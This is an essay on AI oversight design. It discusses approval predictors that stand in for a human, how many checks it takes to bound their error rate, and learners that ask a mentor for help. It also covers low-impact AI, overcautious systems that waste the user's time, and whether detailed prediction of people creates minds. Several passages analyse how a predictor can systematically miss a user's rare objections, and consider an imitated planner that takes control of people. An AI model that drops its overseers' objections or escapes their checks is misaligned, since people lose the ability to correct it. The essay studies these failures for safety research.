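In Yudkowsky's example, a person would say some important thing in at least 1 of 100 rounds of commands. It is sensible to predict for any particular round that the person won't say it, but predicting this for all 100 is catastrophic.

Suppose Arthur works as a pseudo-genie, acting on Hugh's predicted replies and rarely calling him. In 1% of rounds, the real Hugh would say "Stop, and show me what you've spent", and nothing else would keep Arthur from emptying Hugh's account. If the rounds are independent, the chance that the real Hugh would object at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 500 rounds, it is above 99%. A predictor that always gives the most likely reply would be right in 99% of rounds but would never predict an objection.

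Hugh objects in 1% of rounds, so a predictor that never objects agrees with him 99% of the time. No predictor can score higher unless it can tell which rounds he will object to. One that objected at random in 1% of rounds would agree with him only 98.02% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²), so developers who chose between these two predictors by held-out accuracy would pick the one that never objects.

### What sampling repairs

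The random predictor is still the better stand-in for Hugh. If Arthur draws each reply from the predicted distribution instead of taking the most likely one, the simulated Hugh also has a 63% chance of objecting at least once in 100 rounds.

This depends on getting a small probability right. If the predictor puts the chance of an objection at 0.5% instead of 1%, the simulated Hugh objects within 100 rounds only 39% of the time, and at 0.1% only 10% of the time. Sampling also means that Arthur sometimes acts on very unlikely replies. If the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an absurd order that Hugh would never give, Arthur will carry out about 100 such orders in a million rounds, whereas always choosing the most likely reply would produce none. Designers could avoid some of these errors by having Arthur call the real Hugh whenever it samples a drastic order.

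Sampling each round separately fails when the rounds depend on one another. Suppose Hugh asks about his spending exactly once in every 100 bookings, at an unpredictable point. A simulated Hugh with a fixed 1% chance of asking in each round would go all 100 bookings without asking 37% of the time, which the real Hugh never does. A correct predictor would raise the probability the longer Hugh went without asking, from 1% in the first round to 2% in the 51st, 10% in the 91st and 100% in the last.

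Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that leaving out the objection in the 100th round would be a large and visible error. But a predictor can learn the rising pattern only from long runs of rounds with the real Hugh. The pseudo-genie's occasional calls to Hugh supply isolated rounds, and he hasn't been through the previous 99.

There may also be no last round. Yudkowsky imagined a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds. If Arthur accepts fares that are 0.1% higher each time, Hugh has no reason to object to any one increase. But after 1,000 bookings he is paying about 2.7 times as much, and the real Hugh would at some point remember what the journey used to cost.

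Yudkowsky was less worried by a similar case, in which a person checks a plan from ten angles. If each check has a 40% chance of catching a flaw, each will most likely miss it, but ten independent checks would all miss it only 0.6% of the time. He thought a real person's misses would be correlated, so a flaw that got past ten predicted checks would probably get past ten real ones too.

### Counting the checks

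To find out whether a predictor is accurate enough, its developers could ask Hugh about a random sample of cases and compare his answers with the predictions. If the predictor errs at a rate p, and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct predictions in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a run of successes to rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less, which gives:

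n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 correct predictions in a row. The last column below assumes that Hugh takes a minute per answer.

| Error rate to rule out | Correct predictions in a row | Errors per million decisions at that rate | Hugh's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000 | 50 hours |
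| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 | 50,000 hours |

If the developers want Hugh's considered judgement and he spends two hours on each case, 30,000 checks take him 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years.

A good predictor may well fail this test. One that errs once in 20,000 cases is twice as good as the developers require, but has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 checks without an error. If the developers allow one error, they need about 47,400 checks. Hugh's own mistakes are a bigger problem. If he presses the wrong button 1% of the time, even a perfect predictor will disagree with about 300 of his 30,000 answers, and the developers will have to ask him again about each.

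A system could pass the test and still make 100 errors in a million decisions. If any error could be fatal, and the developers want at most a 1% chance of any error in a million decisions, the error rate can be no higher than about 1 in 100 million. Establishing that takes about 300 million checks, or 300 for each decision, and this ratio stays the same however many decisions the system makes.

Counting only catastrophic errors doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, because 30,000 checks without a catastrophe show only that catastrophes are rarer than 1 in 10,000. So random testing alone can't establish that a predictor is safe enough for decisions of this kind. Christiano's strong claim relies instead on an argument that a prediction would have to be absurd to do serious harm.

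### When the cases change

The calculation assumes that the later cases come from the same source as the checked ones. Suppose Arthur passes 30,000 checks on ordinary journeys, and then 1% of its bookings are for weddings and funerals, where it errs 10% of the time. These bookings add 1,000 errors per million decisions, ten times as many as the test seemed to allow. The assumption can also fail if Hugh changes, for instance by having a child, or if the developers retrain the predictor after testing it.

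An agent's own choices also change the cases it meets. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) reviews a result by Ross and Bagnell about systems that learn to imitate a person. They considered an imitator that errs at a rate ε in the situations its human demonstrator gets into. One mistake can take the imitator into situations the demonstrator would have avoided, where its error rate may be much higher, so the limit on its errors over T steps is T²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 100 steps, the limit is 1 error, compared with 0.01 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Ross and Bagnell found a training method that lowers the limit to Tε, but only where the imitator can more or less recover from its mistakes.

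### Asking at random

Developers can keep the checked cases similar to the unchecked ones by continuing to ask people about randomly chosen cases for as long as the system runs. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes this method for a question-answering system. The system first makes its prediction, then a random draw that it can't foresee decides whether a person will answer the same question. The person answers without seeing the prediction, and the system learns from the comparison. Christiano, quoted in the post, says this formally guarantees that there can't be "any noticeable difference" between the cases used for training and the rest.

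Hiding the prediction matters because people who see it may make it come true. In one commenter's example, everybody trusts a system that predicts a fall in a company's shares, so they sell and the shares fall. The commenter also pointed out that several groups might run such systems with separate random draws. Each group would hide its own predictions from the people it asked, but those people might have seen other groups' predictions.

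Random consultation makes the bound on errors more trustworthy, but it is slow to find rare errors. If Arthur asks Hugh about 1% of its decisions, it needs 3 million decisions to complete 30,000 checks. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, it will have made about 300 errors by then, nearly all of them in cases it didn't ask about. If a new kind of journey comes up once in 1,000 bookings, Arthur will ask Hugh about one only once in about 100,000 bookings, after roughly 100 such journeys have been booked. The post also warns that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly while it adjusts to new cases.

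Under this scheme, Hugh is called in about 1% of rounds and objects in 1% of those, so he actually objects about once in 10,000 rounds. The predictor can learn from these calls how often he objects, but the calls rarely record an objection.

### Choosing what to ask

Christiano wanted to make better use of Hugh's time by choosing the most informative questions. He thought prediction errors could cause serious trouble if a system kept making bad predictions about situations it rarely or never checked, or if a few bad predictions were disastrous by themselves. He considered the first problem more important and more fundamental, and he hoped that a method for finding unchecked situations might later help to find dangerous cases before they occurred.

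The open problem was how to find the few questions on which a false hypothesis, such as the simulation hypothesis, and the right one would give different answers. Christiano's predictor is opaque, so people can see its predictions but not the hypotheses behind them.

Developers can't tell from a predicted probability alone whether a question is worth asking. If the predictor gives a 50% chance that Hugh will approve a tight connection before a wedding, Hugh may be torn, or he may have a firm view that the predictor can't determine. In a simple case, developers could distinguish the two by asking the predictor for the chance that he would approve both of two such journeys. If he decides each one as if by tossing a coin, the chance is 25%. If he has a firm view, he will approve both or neither, so the chance is 50%, and one question to Hugh would settle a whole class of cases. But this test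 works only if the predictor gives both possible views a reasonable probability and somebody thinks to ask it about weddings.

### Learners that ask when their models disagree

The difficulty is smaller when the hypotheses are visible. Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that keeps a list of models of its demonstrator, each with a weight that rises or falls as the demonstrator acts. At every step, the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the top-weighted models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

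Suppose one leading model gives a 70% chance that Hugh takes the direct train and a 30% chance that he takes the cheap trains, while another gives 50% for each. The imitator chooses each option with the lower of its two probabilities, 50% and 30%, and asks Hugh in the remaining 20% of cases. It asks only because the models disagree, so if both gave 50% for each option, it would never ask, however undecided Hugh was.

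Cohen and colleagues tested a small version on an imaginary travel agency with three clients. An employee recommends restaurants by choosing four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and a client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't match his tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her an average of 487 times, and no client left. Most steps involved no request for a recommendation, so it asked her about 4% of the recommendations, roughly.

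They also proved that the imitator's rate of asking falls towards zero and that, with high probability, its behaviour approaches the demonstrator's. Unlike the earlier results, these don't require a world that restarts after every failure, but they do require one of the models to be exactly right. A setting called α determines how much weight a model needs to be among the leading models, which are the ones the imitator takes into account. If the correct model starts with weight w, it remains among them throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. For w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, that is 99%. A smaller α is safer, but dividing it by ten makes the proven limit on asking a thousand times weaker.

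The limits are so loose that we can learn little from them about any practical system. If the half-million models in the restaurant example start with equal weights, the limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 2 × 10^50. Another theorem shows that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator does. But even with two actions, 1,000 steps, w = 1/2 and α = 1/10, the formula gives no useful limit unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below 10^−1,000. The 487 questions are better evidence of how the method behaves, though they come from a toy problem in which the correct model was on the list.

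Rare objections are a weak point. Suppose one leading model has Hugh objecting in 1% of rounds and another has him never objecting. The imitator uses the lower figure, zero, so it never objects by itself. It asks Hugh in 1% of rounds, and he objects in 1% of those. The proof that the imitator approaches the demonstrator limits the sum of the cubed differences between them, and 0.01 cubed is one millionth. The imitator could therefore leave out the objection for a million rounds and add only 1 to the sum, whose limit is far larger. Cohen and colleagues note that some events might happen only with the demonstrator in charge, though none should happen only with the imitator in charge. Their method is designed to prevent strange actions and is less able to prevent missing objections.

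The correct model also has to account for everything that affects Hugh's answers. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. Their strongest results also assume that neither the demonstrator nor the world reacts to who chose the earlier actions, so those results do not apply if Hugh answers differently because he missed the last 99 rounds.

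### Learners that ask when a case is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of world models with similarity between cases. In its setting, every action carries some chance of an irreparable error. The agent never observes these chances and can only ask a mentor, who shows what he would do. The agent's total risk of catastrophe over all its decisions has to approach the mentor's.

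They first proved that this is impossible in general. An agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. Their proof divides the possible cases into many sections. The right action in one section gives no information about the right action in the next, much like the contents of Yudkowsky's barrels. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and the risks accumulate. In their construction with its steepness set to 1, an agent that makes a million decisions across 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions, each in a different section, has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

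The positive result requires that the mentor decides by a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also requires local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. The agent follows an ordinary learning method and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks before taking an action if its situation is too far from every case in which the mentor showed it that action.

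*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that have to do well as well as avoid disaster, in a world where they can't undo their actions and never meet exactly the same situation twice. It proves that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls towards zero. It also lowers the limit on the number of questions. For T decisions in situations described by n numbers, the limit grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the later one. The table gives both limits for a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms, so it shows how quickly the limits grow but doesn't forecast a real system.

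| Numbers describing a situation | Questions, 2024 method | Questions, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |
| 100 | 970,000 | 930,000 |

A description of Hugh's journey could easily need 100 numbers, and the agent would then ask about almost everything. Plaut and colleagues say that their method isn't ready for practical use and that the number of questions is "only barely sublinear" when the description needs many numbers. They expect a stock of earlier examples to help considerably.

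The agent also has to measure similarity perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, still a major open problem. The fare, duration and connection time of the wedding journey look just like those of forty journeys that Hugh has approved, so Arthur will ask about it only if its measure of similarity gives enough weight to the occasion. With these methods, Arthur doesn't have to predict what Hugh would say about weddings, but it does have to recognise that a wedding is different. That may be much easier, but the proof assumes that Arthur can do it.

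Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers agents that have no mentor, because a capable one can be costly or impractical at scale. The agent abstains when a case looks unfamiliar. If the cases keep coming from one fixed source, the agent's average shortfall approaches zero, but no method can achieve this when every case is far from anything familiar. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it isn't if Hugh misses the wedding because Arthur declines to book anything.

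In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) proposed a reward-maximising agent that is overly averse to loss because its prior allows for a large negative reward, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good results, it has little to gain from trying something new and, under its prior, a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls below a threshold, and also at random times that become less frequent.

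The number of steps under random mentor control grows roughly as T^(2/3) log T, regardless of how many features a situation has. If the agent values a reward one step later at 90% of its present value, mentors could control up to about 35% of the first million steps under this formula, but only about 5% of the first billion. Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent, when acting by itself, will not be the first to bring about any event that a short enough computable rule can describe. This guarantee might not cover a harm that takes a long description. Their proof assumes that the prior includes the true environment, and their ideal agent is based on one that no computer can run exactly.

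All of these designs use the mentor as the standard, so if Hugh would board the train to the wrong Newport, an agent that asks him at the right moment will board it too.

### Whether caution needs less prediction

Yudkowsky agreed that a genie with known, reliable and complete predictions of its orders could probably become an acceptable pseudo-genie, with much less work than building the genie had taken. But he doubted such predictions would be available and thought a cautious system could do without them.

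Yudkowsky's alternative is a low-impact system, which tries not to affect anything needlessly while it does its task and tells its user about any large effects it expects so that the user can check them. Arthur would book an ordinary train without comment but ask before selling Hugh's car to pay for it. It would probably also ask about many harmless things. Yudkowsky accepted needless checks and needlessly avoided effects so that the system wouldn't have to predict exactly what Hugh would call a harm. An overcautious low-impact system wastes Hugh's time, whereas an approval predictor that wrongly expects a yes does something Hugh would have rejected.

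Arbital's article on task-directed AI lists related ways to make the problem smaller. A task such as buying one ticket has an end, so the system has no reason to keep increasing its effort. A system that has seen examples of burritos can make only things that clearly fall within a narrow boundary around those examples, without knowing everything that people might accept as a burrito. According to the article, such limits might make building a safe system "insanely difficult" rather than "impossibly difficult".

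Yudkowsky warned that a system with a naive definition of low impact would reorganise the whole universe to minimise its impact. He thought it more than 50% likely that a system deciding for itself what is good in the long run would be much harder to build than a cautious one that takes orders.

The wedding supports Christiano's objection that even "do no harm" requires predicting what the user would call a harm. A missed connection is a tiny event by most physical measures, so Arthur will count it as a large effect only if it knows something about what weddings mean to Hugh. Yudkowsky can reply that Arthur only needs to know enough to ask the question, since Hugh will answer it. How much easier this is than predicting the answer depends on how many questions Hugh can tolerate.

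Christiano thought the number would soon become too large to be practical, because the AI systems that advise a person would have to consult people too. Suppose each decision requires advice on ten smaller ones, and this continues for four levels. One decision at the top then takes 11,111 human decisions. If the systems predict the human's reply 99% of the time and consult a real person the other 1%, each decision takes about 0.011 human decisions on average. He thought that insisting on real consultation added relatively little safety and put the system at an enormous disadvantage.

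The two men also disagreed about why anyone should consult a person. Christiano thought people were useful where they could do something the AI couldn't, such as understanding other people, so a strictly superhuman AI would not need them. Yudkowsky answered that people might still have preferable values, or better instincts about blackmail and Pascal's mugging, and that superhuman skill at well-specified problems would not give an AI either of these. On his view, a more capable Arthur would still have to ask Hugh about anything it couldn't work out from what it already knew of him.

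## Whether complete prediction would mean creating minds

Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might predict all of a person's replies by examining a brain molecule by molecule and committing some mindcrime, meaning moral harm inside a computation. In the same Arbital thread, he made Christiano's weak claim, that accurate predictions would make a pseudo-genie as safe as the original genie, conditional on not counting mindcrime as a catastrophe. A genie that phones Hugh does no harm by listening to his answer, but a pseudo-genie that predicts the same answer perfectly might harm somebody in computing it.

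### How a prediction could become a person

The argument starts from the premise that more accurate predictions require computations that more closely resemble the thing predicted. Arbital's introduction to *Mindcrime* gives the example of an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but engineers also need the flow of air over the wings and the forces on the fan blades, which brings the computation closer to a detailed simulation of the plane in flight. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Nonperson Predicates*, makes the same point with the planets. Early astronomers used cycles and epicycles that hardly resembled the solar system. Later astronomers used the laws of gravity to calculate where Uranus should be from moment to moment, and its departures from that path led them to Neptune.

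An AI that tries to predict Hugh as well as possible has a similar reason to represent what goes on inside him. If its model reproduces the processes that make Hugh say things, it also reproduces whatever makes him say that he has feelings. The model would output "yes" when asked whether it is conscious, for much the same reason that Hugh would say yes. Yudkowsky concludes that such a model may be a person.

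If predicting Hugh completely created a mind, it would be wrong to make that mind miserable even if it weren't Hugh, just as it would be wrong to make an identical twin with his habits miserable. The mind might have a simplified memory and a slightly different temper, and it might exist for only an hour. Hugh's permission wouldn't obviously help, since someone else would spend that hour worrying about a missed connection.

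The number of such people could be very large. Suppose Arthur estimates how Hugh's considered judgements would vary by running a detailed model of Hugh through an hour's thought under many slightly different conditions. If the true share of four-star ratings is 70%, Arthur needs about 900 runs to estimate it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. Repeating this for a million decisions would take 900 million simulated hours, or about 1,300 lifetimes of 80 years. Each run would end as soon as it produced a rating. Arbital calls stopping and erasing a conscious program murder, and adds that hypotheses about an unhappy person might themselves be unhappy.

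Arbital's *Mindcrime* therefore warns that the harm could exceed all human tragedy to date, although it would leave humanity's future intact. It also gives a reason to doubt the arithmetic behind this warning. An AI able to model people in such detail might work with a probability distribution over Hugh's possible states and never run one exact Hugh. That would make separate runs unnecessary, but it might not make the computation harmless. Yudkowsky asks people who say that abstraction prevents consciousness how they know, and handling the whole distribution could still involve enough person-like processing to matter morally.

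This problem can also arise when an AI models minds for reasons other than predicting approval. An AI that reads the instructions for a toaster may model what their writer meant, and one that suspects it is inside an alien simulation may model the aliens.

### Predicting without running the process

A prediction can be accurate without modelling every detail. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity without tracking individual molecules, because the differences between molecules average out. Much of what people approve of can be predicted in a similar way. Almost everyone prefers a punctual train to a late one, regardless of differences in their neural activity. Today's digital twins predict survey answers without modelling anyone's brain.

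Prediction seems to require molecular detail partly because we ask for too exact an answer. Arthur might need to know what Hugh had for lunch to predict his reply at 2:10 on Tuesday, but not to predict how his answers vary. Unfamiliar cases are harder, because if nobody like Hugh has ever faced a certain kind of decision, Arthur has no past answers to average and has to work out the answer from some account of how Hugh thinks.

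Another way to avoid simulating Hugh is to store his answers in a table in advance. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a suitable reply to everything that could be said, and few people think that looking up an entry involves any experience. But the table would be too large for Hugh to fill himself. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a journey, there are about a billion possible journeys, and Hugh would need some 2,000 years to rate them at one a minute without stopping. With 100 such facts, the table would have about 10^30 entries. Somebody could fill it by running a detailed model of Hugh, but then any harm would happen while they were filling it.

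The need to limit computation also favours simple predictors. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* describes an agent with a speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Early on, this agent would use low-fidelity models of the human who helps it explore, and it would need evidence before giving slower models much weight. Under such a prior, a detailed simulation of Hugh would have to predict him better than a faster model does to be preferred. But the designers encourage such a simulation if they insist on correct predictions in every case.

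A quick reaction is easier to predict with little computation than the result of long thought. If Hugh glances at a fare and gives it two stars, a predictor may need only to recognise a pattern. Now suppose he spends two weeks arranging travel for forty wedding guests, dividing the problem into parts, abandoning one approach and returning to another. To arrive at his plan, the predictor also has to decide which parts to work on, and it may need to plan about as competently as Hugh does. So Arthur is more likely to need something that resembles thinking for the considered judgements that Christiano wanted it to predict than for quick ratings.

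A predictor can, however, match the results of Hugh's thinking without copying his thoughts. A chess program can often predict a grandmaster's move by finding the best one, using a search that no grandmaster performs. Developers may not have to design the planning, since a network can learn it from examples. But finding the best option gives the wrong prediction when the person makes a mistake. To predict that Hugh will forget his aunt's wheelchair, Arthur has to know how Hugh's planning goes wrong, and one way to find out is to follow it step by step.

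Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who helped design the imitator that asks for help when its models disagree, criticise a frightening version of the planning argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. In this version, an imitator of human planners must contain a part that can plan, and that part will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and will then control them. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitating people requires human planning, which is "a bit lazy", not perfect planning that uses every available resource. They also point out that a planning subroutine only outputs a plan. If Arthur works out that Hugh would email the hotel, the email is a value in the computer's memory until something sends it.

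This is a good reply to the fear that the subroutine will take over, but it doesn't remove the worry about mindcrime. A subroutine that plans a bit lazily, towards Hugh's goals and with Hugh's blind spots, is more like a human mind than a perfect optimiser is. Cohen and Hutter also argue, more reassuringly, that a planner needs to know the consequences of its possible actions but doesn't need to identify itself with any part of the world, and that current planning algorithms appear to have no such theory of identity. If being a person requires a sense of self, a program could plan without being a person. But Arthur may also have to predict what Hugh would say about himself, and for that it needs something that functions like Hugh's self-image.

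### Whether a running model would have experiences

If a program can't have experiences, even an exact copy of Hugh's thinking would contain no one who could be harmed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the question of whether machines might harm people and other morally relevant beings from the question of the machines' own moral status. Mindcrime raises both questions, because the being that the machine harms would be part of its own computation.

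Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. To them, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away, complain and avoid the cause next time. Anything with the right organisation can then be in pain, whatever it is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a related view with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace one of Hugh's neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way, then replace another, until no neurons are left. Hugh behaves normally throughout and says that his coffee tastes as it always did. If his experience had faded, he would be completely wrong about it, although nothing in his reasoning had changed. It seems more plausible that he still tastes the coffee. A functionalist can then extend the thought experiment by replacing all the chips with one program that does the same job.

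On the biological view, experience depends on what a living brain physically does. John Searle, its best-known defender, compared a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which leaves nobody wet. The strongest form of the view is based on what neurons do, so it doesn't have to rule out silicon. Neurons use energy, repair themselves, respond to hormones and help to keep a body alive, and the only beings that nearly everyone agrees are conscious have brains that do all this. Chalmers's chips copy only the neurons' signals, and a chip that could replace a neuron in every respect might have to be alive too.

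The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion about ordinary computers for a different reason. It ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and in an ordinary computer they do this in much the same way whether the program simulates a brain or does accounting.

Functionalists can answer Searle that simulating some activities is a way of doing them. A simulated calculator really adds, and a simulated chess player really plays chess. The two sides disagree about whether feeling is like these activities or like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce. No experiment on a predictor's outputs could settle this, because both sides expect a perfect emulation of Hugh to say that it has feelings.

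Under functionalism, not every approval predictor is a person. A formula that adds a star for each hour saved has nothing that works like worry or relief, and most functionalists would also rule out the lookup table, because its inner workings are nothing like a mind's. They would find the models in between hardest to classify. Personhood may also come in degrees, as a commenter beneath *Nonperson Predicates* suggested, in which case a moderately detailed model of Hugh would matter morally, but less than Hugh does.

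Even someone who doubts functionalism has a reason to be careful about scale. If there is only a 10% chance that the detailed model feels anything, the expected number of lifetimes with feeling in the earlier example is 10% of 1,300, or 130.

### What scientists can copy so far

The most literal way to predict a person is to emulate their brain. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computational model that aims to match a brain's biological components and its internal, causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. To build one, scientists have to record the brain's activity, reconstruct its wiring and put both into a working model.

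Researchers can't yet emulate the whole brain of any animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the full report, says that nobody has recorded a whole brain at single-cell resolution, even in a worm or a fly. It says emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons are possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at the low end. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

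Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes how a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that researchers in Germany have shown that the JUPITER supercomputer could run a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as the human cortex has. But a network of the right size isn't a copy of anyone. Tangermann quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny, who says that scientists can make simulations the size of a brain but "we can’t make simulations of the brain".

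They lack measurements. The cost of mapping the wiring has fallen from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may approach $1 by 2030. At that price, a map of Hugh's 86 billion neurons would still cost $86 billion, and it would show how they connect but not what they do. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which argues that measurement limits how faithfully anyone can copy a particular brain. The most detailed method, electron microscopy, generally needs preserved tissue, so it can't follow a living person whose opinions change. In 2024, researchers used it to map about one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The reviewers expect models of individuals to combine small detailed maps like this with statistics from other brains and scans of the living person.

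Progress may still be fast. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the map by hand would cost at least $7 billion. Max Schons, who led the emulation report, now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, but not the next few years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that will spend five years collecting data to train a model of the human brain, and reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

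The molecular examination that Yudkowsky imagined is far beyond current methods. With only partial data, the moral problem of creating a mind could arise well before accurate prediction, although his remark put the two together. Suppose scientists fill the gaps in Hugh's scan with averages from other people. If functionalism is right, the result might be a person, but one who disagrees with Hugh about trains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions that emulations might one day provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but it sets aside both that use and the emulations' moral status.

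### Characters that language models play

A digital twin of Hugh is a character that a language model plays. Schons, quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", but reserves "emulation" for copying the architecture that produced the behaviour. The summary of his team's report illustrates the difference by comparing AI that imitates a brain to glass crystals that imitate a diamond.

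The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that people think of a chatbot as playing a role. If its character says it is afraid, the line suits the part, and there need not be anyone who is afraid, just as nobody dies when an actor plays Hamlet. The comparison helps explain why the same network can be Hugh in one conversation and his sister in the next. But an actor has feelings apart from the role, and people disagree about whether a language model does.

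Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there was a realistic chance that some AI systems would be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that companies should begin assessing their systems. This leaves open whether any experiences would belong to the network, which stays the same from one conversation to the next, or to the character, which ends with the conversation. If they belonged to the character, a developer who asked for a million predictions in separate conversations might have created a million short-lived beings, whereas if they belonged to the network there would be at most one.

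A character's statements about its feelings are poor evidence for or against its having them. A network that learned from human writing will write convincingly about fear whether or not anything in it is afraid. How the network produces the words could be more informative. If it predicts "I'm afraid" from the surrounding words alone, a functionalist has little reason to see fear in it. A functionalist has more reason to do so if an internal state changes what the character notices, remembers and decides across many situations, as fear does in a person.

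The poor accuracy of digital twins shows that a twin isn't much like the individual it imitates, but it doesn't settle whether complete prediction would create minds. The argument for mindcrime doesn't depend on the model being the same person as Hugh, since an inaccurate model of him could still be a person.

### A test for what isn't a person

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that takes a computation and returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. An AI could then use only the models that passed. Knowing some necessary conditions for consciousness would be enough to build the test, even without a complete explanation of consciousness.

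A test that returns "don't know" for every model meets the definition but is useless. To be useful, it has to clear models that predict people well enough for the AI's work. In 2008, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial example.

Approving broad categories of simulation, such as every simulation of gravity, can't solve the problem, because a large enough system of moving bodies could in principle carry out the steps of any program, including one that models Hugh. Arbital also describes a problem it calls the nearest unblocked strategy. If the test blocks the best ways of modelling people, an AI that searches for accuracy will turn to the next best, which is unusually likely to be a loophole that nobody foresaw. For example, if the test forbids any single program above a certain complexity, the most accurate permitted predictor might be two smaller programs that exchange messages and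 together amount to a forbidden one.

Searching for accuracy also selects the test's mistakes, much as Arthur's search selected wrong top scores. If the test wrongly clears a few models that are people, and more detail improves accuracy, those models will be among the best predictors left, and the AI will tend to pick one of them.

The test could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If developers run a program to ask it whether it is conscious, and it is, they have already created a conscious program. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that even a subtler analysis might create a person as one of its steps. The developers would have to check the test before using it, and they couldn't use the same test for that.

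Christiano thought an AI could avoid the worst of this by predicting approval. In the comments under Arbital's article, he wrote that even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky is enough to tell that Yudkowsky would object to being literally simulated. An AI aiming for Yudkowsky's approval would apply this to its own thinking as well as its actions. It could avoid doubtful computations or ask about them, as long as there weren't too many. It could also consider its purpose in running a program, since trying to predict what somebody will do is itself a warning sign.

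Yudkowsky objected that the AI might have to commit mindcrime to find out what counts as mindcrime. He agreed that an AI with unlimited understanding of people could detect it easily, but asked how the AI would get that understanding. He thought a system could hear him talk about consciousness at length and still be unsure how to apply his words to computer programs. Christiano didn't see why such questions should be radically harder than others a predictor would have to answer.

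They were repeating their earlier disagreement about the standard of accuracy. If Hugh would obviously object to a simulation that suffers for an hour, Arthur can predict that without simulating him. But a borderline program, half statistics and half something like a memory, is as unfamiliar as the tenth barrel. Hugh may have no settled opinion about it, so asking him might not help either.

### Leaving people out

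A more drastic safeguard is to build AI that doesn't model people in detail. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that understands materials and technology very well but may use only an approved class of models for minds. It is named after the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided discussing what went on in people's heads. Such a genie would avoid mindcrime, find it harder to manipulate its programmers, and not think about distant superintelligences.

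One way to build it would be to have the AI detect when a problem is turning into one about minds and switch to an approved model. That requires a nonperson predicate with no loopholes, so the earlier difficulties remain. Another way is to use an AI whose algorithms people fully understand, and have them approve each new subject before the AI models it. If the AI proposed one every second, they would have 86,400 to check each day. A commenter doubted that anybody would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that an AI that was safe only until it started thinking about people had something deeply wrong with it, which would probably cause trouble anyway.

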